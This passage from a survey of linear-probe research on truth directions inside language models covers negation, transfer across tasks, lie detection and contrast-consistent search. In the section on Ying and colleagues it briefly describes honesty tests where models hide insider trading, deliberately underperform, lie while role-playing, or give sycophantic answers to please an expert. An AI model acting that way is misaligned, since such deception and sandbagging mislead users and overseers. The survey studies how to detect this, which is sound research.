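| 2 | 1 | 5 | −5 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The probe classifies affirmative sentences perfectly in every row, so testing on them cannot show which row describes a given model. It gets every negated sentence wrong when P is longer and every one right when G is longer. When the two are equal, it cannot separate true negated sentences from false ones. When G has length 1 and P has length 2, the probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.99 and "Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.95. These probabilities should sum to one, so the probe badly fails the coherence requirement that Herrmann and Levinstein set for beliefs.

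The same equation accounts for the rotation in LLaMA-2-13B. True and false affirmative statements separate along G + P, and negated ones along G − P. These two vectors point in nearly opposite directions when P is much longer than G, are at right angles when the lengths are equal, and nearly coincide when G is much longer.

It also shows why including negated statements in training helps. If half the training statements are negated, the true ones average out to G and the false ones to −G, so P cancels and the probe direction is G alone. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used this cancellation to estimate both vectors in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Adding the difference between the true and false averages for affirmative statements to the same difference for negated ones gives G, up to scale. Subtracting the negated difference from the affirmative one gives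 P, also up to scale.

Adding a few negated statements barely changes the direction of the mean difference. If about 3% of the training statements contain a negation, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's enlarged set, the mean difference points along G + 0.93P instead of G + P. Their classifier was a neural network and need not follow this formula, but the calculation may explain why adding 550 negated sentences to 16,000 others made so little difference.

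Bürger and colleagues found the two-direction structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. They used it to build a classifier that learns from both affirmative and negated statements. The classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. It reached 95% on scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

### How the balance changes with layer and model

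Bürger and colleagues analyzed a single layer in each model. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They saw a reversed ranking of negated city statements in layers 4 to 10, but by the middle layers, probes fitted only to affirmative statements worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

They also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along each of the two directions. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general direction for about 0.10. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. In later layers, the general direction dominated and the polarity-dependent direction's share shrank.

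These shares fit the equation surprisingly well. If we read them as squared lengths, P is about 1.9 times as long as G at layer 7, which is close to the table row with lengths 1 and 2, where the AUROC is 0. The equal shares at layer 12 match the row with equal lengths. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a temporary stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. That narrows Bürger and colleagues' claim but doesn't refute their equation, which can hold at every layer if the lengths change from one layer to the next.

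Poulis and colleagues also compared the directions of probes from different layers. For simple factual statements, the early-layer probes pointed in different directions and the late-layer probes pointed in similar ones, with a sharp change in the middle of the network. The general direction therefore grows and becomes more stable across layers.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared eight Llama models. In each model, they fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested each probe on negated statements about the same topic. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

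| Models | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four kinds of probe that Bao and colleagues tried gave almost the same results. Bao and colleagues therefore dispute that poor probing methods caused the failures Levinstein and Herrmann saw. They argue that weaker models don't represent truth in the same way for a statement and its negation, so no probe could find a consistent representation in them.

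The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. In terms of the equation, an AUROC above 0.5 means only that G is longer than P at the chosen layer. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, picking the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. A layer can separate true from false very well for each polarity while P is still longer than G. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equal in the instruction-tuned version. Success on four of six topics is about what one would expect at that layer, and a deeper layer might have succeeded on all six.

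Size alone cannot explain the results either. LLaMA-30B has about four times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, but the classifiers that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on it failed even in its last layers, well past the depth at which the probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had recovered. LLaMA-30B is an older model, and its classifiers were trained on messier sentences. Either difference could be responsible, and the published comparisons do not separate them.

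Bao and colleagues also ruled out the more basic worry that probes might produce a truth direction from any large set of numbers. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted the same probes to statements about animals, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Probes fitted to single statements in the trained model also did better than chance on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", which bears on the requirement that a belief state handle compound sentences. They did less well with "or" on three of the topics.

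### What the reversed probes had found

An AUROC near 0 means that a probe separates true sentences from false ones but ranks them in reverse, so the early-layer probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were detecting something closely connected to the facts, though not the truth of the sentence.

For city statements, P may record that the city and country belong together, an association the model retrieves before it has taken account of "not". The product tp, which sets the sign of P, is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". It is +1 exactly when the city is in the country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". For number comparisons, with "smaller than" in the role of "not", tp is +1 whenever the first number is larger. If P does record this association, it is Marks and Tegmark's close-association feature,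 at least for cities, and "polarity-dependent truth direction" is a misleading name for it.

This reading also fits the order of the layers, since a model must retrieve the location of Paris before it can compute whether "Paris is not in Japan" is true. Poulis and colleagues similarly infer that the early layers have not yet computed truth. Running an early-layer probe on "France is in the city of Paris" would test this reading directly, since a probe that detects association should give that false sentence a high score.

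If a probe fails on negation at a particular layer, its direction doesn't represent truth consistently, so that direction can't be a belief state by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. The model may still have such a state, because G can be present in the same activations and become visible after training on opposites or a few layers later. Evidence against a shared direction would have to come from a model in which balanced training fails at every layer. Llama-2-7B is the most likely candidate among the models here, but Bao and colleagues trained only on affirmative statements in their negation test and looked at one layer.

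Passing the test is also limited evidence, particularly if the probe's training data included negated statements on the same topic. Marks and Tegmark's result is more informative because training on negated city statements improved performance on a different topic, negated Spanish translations.

Even then, G might not be a single feature. The two-direction equation allows for any property that could reverse a truth signal, and negation is just the one that researchers thought to vary. Suppose part of G reversed when the sentence was in French. Probes fitted to English statements would include that part, and they would pass every English test with or without "not". Bürger and colleagues found that G works on topics and sentence types that were not in its training data, which makes hidden reversals less likely. But each such test rules out only the reversals it covers. Cancelling the part that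 reverses in French would require a mixture of English and French training sentences, just as a mixture of affirmative and negated sentences cancels P.

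## Whether one direction covers different topics, tasks and kinds of truth

Besides whether they contain a "not", statements differ in their subject, in how many steps they take to check, and in the sense in which they are true. "Peter Pan can fly", for example, is true only in a story. A direction that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement should work across all these differences. Some researchers who tested this reported one broad direction and others reported a separate direction for each task, partly because they were measuring different things.

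### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

In most of the experiments so far, the model read a sentence that researchers had written, and a probe estimated whether it was true. In other studies, the model answered a question in its own words, and a probe predicted whether the answer was right. Papers use the word "truthfulness" for both, although the first kind of label marks whether a given sentence is true and the second marks whether the model answered correctly.

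Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers accordingly. A probe that read the model's belief would give this answer a high score, even though it is labeled incorrect. A probe that detects such mistakes must therefore use something other than belief, possibly the model's uncertainty or information that is in the activations but did not affect the answer.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found signs of both in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They put questions from ten datasets to Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and their instruction-tuned versions. Their probes worked best at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.85 at those tokens and 0.71 at the last token of the response.

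They then sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. Across the four models, probes identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but identified questions on which a model kept giving the same wrong answer with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67. We would expect this if the probes mostly detected uncertainty. But Mistral-7B-Instruct became more accurate when a probe chose among its 30 answers, by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question that it usually got wrong, so the activations must have contained some information about which answer was right.

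Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other datasets and reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so no score could fall below 0.5. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a shared signal because of how they were calculated. A much simpler method, which takes the lowest of the model's output scores for the tokens of its answer, did about as well as the transferred probes on most pairs of datasets. The probes beat it mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms.

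### Probes at right angles

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) also studied models' own answers, but they compared the probes' directions as well as their scores. They trained one logistic-regression probe on each of seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main results are for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini behaved similarly.

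Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite. Most probes also did much worse outside their own dataset. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both general-knowledge sets, were an exception. Their cosine similarity was above 0.7, and each worked on the other's questions.

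Azizian and colleagues found that even a probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of separate probes for the six datasets, chosen using labeled answers from the seventh, also did worse. A more flexible classifier made of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets. Azizian and colleagues concluded that models probably have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

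*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even smaller cosines between directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. No pair had a cosine above 0.31 in any of the five models, or above 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Small cosines are weaker evidence for separate truth signals than they seem. In the invented example from the first section, truth adds 2 to the first number of an activation, fame adds 4 to both numbers, and logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). Suppose that in a second dataset the distractor is sentence length, which adds 4 to the first number and subtracts 4 from the second. Logistic regression now finds (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0 with (1, −1), even though truth still adds 2 to the first number.

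| Statement in the second dataset | Activation | Score from the first dataset's probe, (1, −1) | Score from its own probe, (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (3, −2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, long | (1, −2) | 3 | −1 |
| True, short | (−1, 2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, short | (−3, 2) | −5 | −1 |

Truth changes the activations in exactly the same way in both datasets, but the two probes are at right angles because each has tilted to avoid a different distractor. The first dataset's probe also has an AUROC of only 0.75 on the second. Probes trained on single datasets can therefore fail to transfer even when the datasets share a truth direction. Azizian and colleagues' mixed training is a better test, because a probe trained on data with several distractors has to avoid them all, though six datasets may not include the distractors that matter in the seventh.

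### Harder statements and unfamiliar wording

Difficulty could also explain some failures of transfer, since these datasets range from trivia to multi-step mathematics. To test this, Poulis and colleagues wrote true and false statements that take an increasing number of steps to check. Some are single statements about cities, some join two such statements with "and", and others require counting, such as "Exactly two of these cities are in France: Paris, Athens, Lyon." Their arithmetic statements contain one, two or three operations.

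In layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe for plain city statements still worked on pairs joined by "and". It also worked on counting statements about lists of two cities, which the model can handle by checking each city separately, without counting. It did poorly on lists of five or six. A probe fitted to lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one fitted to lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the truth of the longer lists that the probe fitted to lists of two did not capture. Even probes fitted directly to counting statements became much less accurate once the lists had three cities.

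The results for arithmetic are harder to interpret. Probes fitted to single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" did worse on two operations and worse still on three. But true and false statements with several operations overlapped heavily even along the direction fitted to them. The model may be unable to work out such sums while reading them, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether it could answer them. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement covers only questions that a model ought to be able to answer, so this failure is weak evidence about whether the model has a belief state. Longer lists and sums also make sentences longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the probes.

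Their probe fitted only to single sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the plain, negated and joined city statements, which supports a broad truth direction. Sums and city statements share almost no wording, so both must contain some common signal that correlates with truth.

The direction a probe finds also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple factual statements, the two probe directions were nearly at right angles, but different ways of asking for a verdict gave similar directions. Asking for a verdict also improved transfer from arithmetic to the city statements, to an average of 1.0 for single sums. When they kept the question but removed the word "Answer", the direction was close to the one for bare statements. This suggests that a probe at "Answer:" partly picks up the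 verdict the model is about to give, while a probe at the end of a bare sentence picks up whatever the model computes when no verdict is requested.

Poulis and colleagues tested their probes on statements the probes had not been fitted to. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead altered the wording and trained a new probe on the altered text, so a poor result cannot come from fitting the probe to the wrong dataset. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged clauses in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They tested ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

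On the original sentences from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, the probes' AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was at least 0.96, but it fell as alterations made the text less probable under the model. The decline was just as steep for multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in their usual form. Translation worsened the probes' performance without making the text noticeably less probable, perhaps partly because machine translation introduces errors. Negation had almost no effect on the retrained neural-network probe, which supports the view that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from how they trained their classifier.

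Haller and colleagues concluded that truth representations depend on a superficial resemblance to the training text. But the model's direct answers about whether statements were true also became less reliable as the text grew stranger, and they declined more steeply than the probes did. The model may therefore have failed to interpret the garbled sentences. The probes' decline makes it harder to argue that the representations meet Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and coherence requirements, since a belief should stay the same when a statement is reworded. It is not evidence that the model uses a different direction for each wording, because a new probe would have found that direction.

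### Training on more than forty datasets

If a probe trained on one dataset tilts to avoid that dataset's distractors, a probe trained on many datasets should do better on new ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets from 17 kinds of task and trained on more than 40 of them. They then tested on eight datasets from three kinds of task left out of training: sentence completion, short factual answers and summarization. They mostly used LLaMA-2-7B-chat, but also tested the 13B chat model and Mistral-7B.

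A logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but 54% accurate on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was right gave 63% accuracy on those eight. A probe trained on many datasets reached about 70% on unseen tasks, 14 points better than an earlier probe trained on a single dataset. The variety of training datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and about ten examples from each dataset were enough for good performance.

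Liu and colleagues' results don't directly contradict those of Azizian and colleagues, because Liu's probes judged text that the model had read rather than the model's own mistakes. The false answers were wrong options from multiple-choice questions or convincing ones written by another model. An accuracy of 70% on unseen tasks shows that some of what the probe learned carries over, but it still leaves many errors. The probe is also more complicated than a single direction in the residual stream. For each dataset, Liu and colleagues found the attention heads (the separate parts of an attention step) whose outputs best predicted truth, then joined the outputs of all the selected heads into one long vector. The probe's score adds up readings from different parts of the model, so it may combine several signals.

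### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues compared kinds of truth more directly. They built matched sets of true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes"
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, where the model's reply calls a described action wrong or not wrong.

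The experimenters asked Gemini 3 Pro to write the first four types of claim and to negate them in varied ways, so that a false statement might contain "not", a changed number or a wrong name. They presented each of these statements as the model's reply to a request to "tell me a fact". The ethical statements came from an existing dataset.

They also created two datasets of lies. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's, and as honest if the expert's answer matched the original one. In the other dataset, called expectation-inverted, the prompts begin by telling the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person". True statements count as lies because the user has asked for false ones.

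Ying and colleagues' main results use activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the whole reply. Every probe classified statements of its own type almost perfectly.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| Any of the five types | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional statements | 0.60 |
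| Expectation-inverted lies | The five types | About 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | About as high as the best single probe |

Probes trained on each of the five types of truth worked on the other types and on most of the earlier honesty tests, in which a model hides insider trading, deliberately underperforms or lies while playing a role. This is strong evidence for a broad signal, because the training data for the definitions probe included no statements about chromosomes or ethics. But the probes failed on both new kinds of lie.

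The probe's AUROC of about 0.55 on expectation-inverted lies fits neither interpretation of what it detects. If it detected literal truth, its AUROC would be near 0, because the true statements count as lies here and it would rank them in the wrong order. Detecting honesty as Ying and colleagues define it would give an AUROC near 1. Under the dishonest prompt, the probe's scores barely depended on whether the statement was true.

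The sycophancy result could be what a belief detector should give. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a professor might be lying to please the professor, or it might have changed its mind. If it changed its mind, a belief detector should score the new answer like any other sincere answer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changed its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and less often when it had been confident in its original answer, as we would expect of someone weighing expert advice. A probe trained on these answers distinguishes them from the honest ones almost perfectly, so the activations contain some information about the change. That information could reflect a lingering belief in the original answer, or only that the expert's answer was unexpected.

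### A better measure of similarity

Ying and colleagues explained why plain cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations contain 8,192 numbers, but in these data most of the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and this lowers their cosine without affecting their scores. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records this variation, the similarity between probes w_A and w_B is

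cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the example with long and short sentences, the plain cosine is 0 but the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.24, which reflects the partial transfer.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), and the plain cosine for 56%. This undermines any argument that infers separate truth signals from small plain cosines, including part of Azizian and colleagues' case. But it is weak evidence about how the model represents truth. The probe trained on the test dataset classifies that dataset almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate with its scores will almost inevitably separate true from false too. Ying and colleagues found the same close relationship in simulated data,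 without a language model, which confirms that it is a property of linear probes.

Using the Mahalanobis cosine also doesn't make probes transfer where they previously failed. Probes for factual statements still miss sycophantic lies, and that cosine between them and the sycophancy probe is correspondingly low.

### What a joint probe can prove

Ying and colleagues take the success of the probe trained on all their datasets as evidence that the model has domain-general truth directions. But such a probe does not imply that the model has a single notion of truth. For example, a model could record the truth of city statements in the first number of an activation and the truth of sums in the second, and a single probe could use both.

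| Statement | Activation | City probe, (1, 0) | Sum probe, (0, 1) | Joint probe, (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The joint probe classifies everything correctly because it is the sum of two narrow probes, although the model has no general truth signal. With thousands of dimensions available, such a sum can work for many subjects at once. Azizian and colleagues' results resemble this case. One probe trained on all seven of their datasets worked about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes.

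Testing a probe on a subject absent from its training data can distinguish one shared signal from a sum of narrow signals for separate subjects. A sum of signals for cities and Spanish words, for example, would score every arithmetic statement at about 0. The probes for the five types of truth work on one another's types, and Liu and colleagues' probe works modestly well on subjects it was not trained on. The joint probe also succeeds on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, but its training data included them, so this success cannot show that they share a signal with the five types.

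The joint probe must also score true statements high after "Please tell me a fact" and false ones high after the prompt to be dishonest, which a literal truth direction cannot do. The equation for negation in the previous section shows how this could happen. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, as before, and let c be +1 for an ordinary prompt and −1 for the dishonest one. If the activation is tG + tcQ, a probe along Q gives the required scores in both cases, whereas a probe along G gives the wrong scores after the dishonest prompt. Q could represent something as simple as "this reply is what the user asked for", which would be a very general feature but not a belief.

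To separate broad directions from narrow ones, Ying and colleagues developed a method called Stratified INLP. They trained a probe on all the datasets, deleted its direction from every activation and trained again. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion replaces each activation h with

h − (h · v)v

Each round yielded a new direction at right angles to the previous ones. The first general direction had an accuracy of at least 0.85 on every dataset, and later ones also did well. After the general directions and those shared by several datasets were deleted, probes trained on a single dataset were still accurate on that dataset, but most were close to chance on the others.

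This shows that both broad and narrow directions can be extracted from the same activations. In the invented example, however, the method would also find (1, 1) first and classify it as general. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be combinations of narrow ones, which fits their steering results, where most of the narrow directions worked better.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased the information that identifies one type of truth and retrained the probes. The probes for other types still worked perfectly on their own types, which should not have happened if the model had a single truth signal. Some of them stopped transferring to particular types but still transferred to others. To explain this pattern, they fitted a model in which any group of datasets can share directions. The fit gave most weight to directions shared by three to six datasets, and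 little to directions shared by all or used by only one. The exact numbers depend on a penalty that favors few groups, so they should not be taken literally, but neither a single belief state nor fully separate signals would make probes fail on some types and not others.

Training a model as a chat assistant changes how much the directions overlap. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes for the factual types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions it was 0.62 and 0.59. The Qwen models behaved similarly, but only when Ying and colleagues constrained the probes more strongly. They suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the experiment shows only a correlation and doesn't test whether the shift causes the behavior. Results about the breadth of a truth direction in a base model may not hold for the assistant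 built from it.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

The probes discussed so far classify every statement as true or false, but a model often receives claims it has no information about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each. Some of the test statements were about real cities, drugs and word meanings, and others used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

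They gave the standard probes, including the mean-difference probe and Bürger and colleagues' classifier, a way to abstain when a score fitted neither class. The probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. Classifying them as false might be reasonable, since a random claim about an unknown city is probably wrong, but classifying them as true is not. So a confident score from a two-way probe may not mean that the model represents the statement as either true or false.

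Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained three separate classifiers, for true, false and neither, each against the other two classes. The "true" and "false" directions were far from opposite, and the researchers concluded that models do not encode truth and falsehood along one axis. A single truth axis could also produce this result if familiar and invented names differed along a second axis. Suppose true statements have the activation (1, 1), false ones (−1, 1) and statements with invented names (0, −1). The difference in means between true statements and the rest is (1.5, 1), and for false statements it is (−1.5, 1). The cosine between these directions is −0.38, not −1, even though true and false statements are exact opposites on the first axis.

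Familiarity seems to matter. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined the same 16 models in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then moved one group of untrue statements into the "true" class and retrained it. Adding invented statements changed how the probe classified 4.8% of city statements, 12.2% of medical statements and 40.6% of word-meaning statements. Adding familiar statements from fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, changed at most 8.2%.

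Only the labels changed, and the model's activations stayed the same throughout, but Dies and colleagues interpret the large changes as instability in the model's representation of truth. The result shows that it is hard to separate true statements from both invented and false ones with a single line, particularly for word meanings. The word-meaning dataset also contains 3,500 invented statements and only about 2,500 true ones, so the relabeled statements dominated the "true" class. This imbalance can't fully explain the result, because the fictional statements about words were nearly as numerous as the true ones and had a much smaller effect.

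Fictional statements were easy to keep apart because their activations lay far from those of ordinary true statements. For cities, they were on average about four times as far from the true statements as the invented statements were. This is compatible with Ying and colleagues' finding that probes transfer between fictional and empirical truth, because two groups of statements can be far apart while true and false statements differ along the same direction in both. A model could mark a statement as fiction along one direction and mark whether it is true in the story along another. The direction that Ying and colleagues' probes share would then track truth in whatever world the text describes, so "Peter Pan can fly" would count as true. Herrmann and Levinstein call this "truth at world w", which is different from a belief about the actual world.

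## Finding a truth direction without labels

Most of the probes discussed so far learned from statements that people had labeled true or false. These labels record what people think is true, which may differ from what the model represents. Suppose researchers label 100 statements and get five wrong, while the model represents all 100 correctly. A direction that tracks truth in the model would match 95 of the labels, but a direction that tracks what an educated person would say could match all 100. Training on the labels would favor the second direction, so the probe would repeat the five human mistakes even though the model represents those statements correctly.

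Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was an attempt to avoid this problem, though it failed on negated sentences in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) based it on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They expected few other features in a model's activations to follow this rule, so a direction that did would probably be related to truth.

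### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher writes a contrast pair, which is a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. One of the answers must be right, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each, called h⁺ for the "Yes" version and h⁻ for the "No" version.

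These activations differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other is false. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation, μ⁺, from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation, μ⁻, from every "No" activation. The effect of truth remains after this normalization as long as "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

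A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true:

p⁺ = σ(w · (h⁺ − μ⁺) + b) and p⁻ = σ(w · (h⁻ − μ⁻) + b)

Here b is a constant that shifts every score. Training adjusts w and b to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes a pair unless at least one probability is close to 0.

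| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 sum to one, so the loss is just the square of the smaller output, 0.1² = 0.01. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 also sum to one, but their loss is 0.5² = 0.25, which is 25 times as large. The trained probe's answer to a question is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

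The CCS loss is the same whether the probe outputs 0.1 for a statement and 0.9 for its negation or the reverse. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so no score could fall below 50%. They also described a way to decide without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, one of them is false, so "A and B" must be false too. The group that contains "A and B" is then the false one, provided that the model can evaluate joined statements.

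### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0, which are all small and old by current standards. The ten datasets included product reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. T0's developers had trained it on nine of the ten, so the averages leave it out. Averaged over the other five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. CCS did worst on GPT-J, the only model with the same basic design as the Llama models. Its accuracy there was 61.7%, which was still better than asking GPT-J directly.

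In another test, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with absurd answers, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA may have been confused by an unfamiliar prompt rather than led to imitate falsehoods, since they found that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect. The absurd answers also hardly affected the other five models. The test is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that CCS can recover what a model knows even when it answers wrongly.

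Probes trained on one dataset also worked on others. One trained only on Amazon reviews was 71.8% accurate on average across the datasets, which suggests that different tasks share a signal. However, Burns and colleagues labeled the two groups in whichever way gave the higher accuracy on each test set, so a probe that ranked answers backwards on a new task would have counted as a success.

### Any property of the questions can satisfy the loss

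In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues rejected the assumption that few features follow the same rule as truth. Their first theorem is that for any yes-or-no property of questions, some probe with the lowest possible loss answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with that property.

To prove this, let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two parts of the loss are then

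consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is h, so the probe's answer is the value of the property.

The property could be whether the question begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet.

| Question | Correct answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
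|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Can pigs fly? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Was Mozart a composer? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

This probe has a perfect loss, just like one that answers every question correctly.

The second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any list of answers, there is another probe that gives the answers on the list and has the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the list, the new probe replaces both probabilities with one minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The theorem uses a corrected confidence loss, which also rewards probabilities close to 1.

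Neither theorem proves that CCS will find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might be unable to compute the property from the model's activations, and that even if it could, training might lead to another direction. A first-letter probe would need a direction on which the "Yes" version of "Can pigs fly?" and the "No" version of "Was Mozart a composer?" both score high, and there is little reason to expect a model to represent that combination prominently. The theorems do show that a low loss is not in itself a reason to think a probe has found truth.

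Requiring a probe to handle "and" correctly would rule out many arbitrary properties. The first-letter probe, for example, outputs "Yes" for "Can pigs fly, and was Mozart a composer?" but "No" for the second half alone. Farquhar and colleagues expect that stricter methods would still have trouble with other people's beliefs. A model that predicts internet text well probably represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people think, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined flat-earth world.

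### Random words and a character called Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features these methods find in practice. They used T5-11B, its instruction-tuned version, T5-FLAN-XXL, and DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B. They compared CCS with two simpler methods that use the difference between the two activations in each pair. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences vary most, then classifies each question by which side of zero it falls on. The other uses k-means to sort the differences into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

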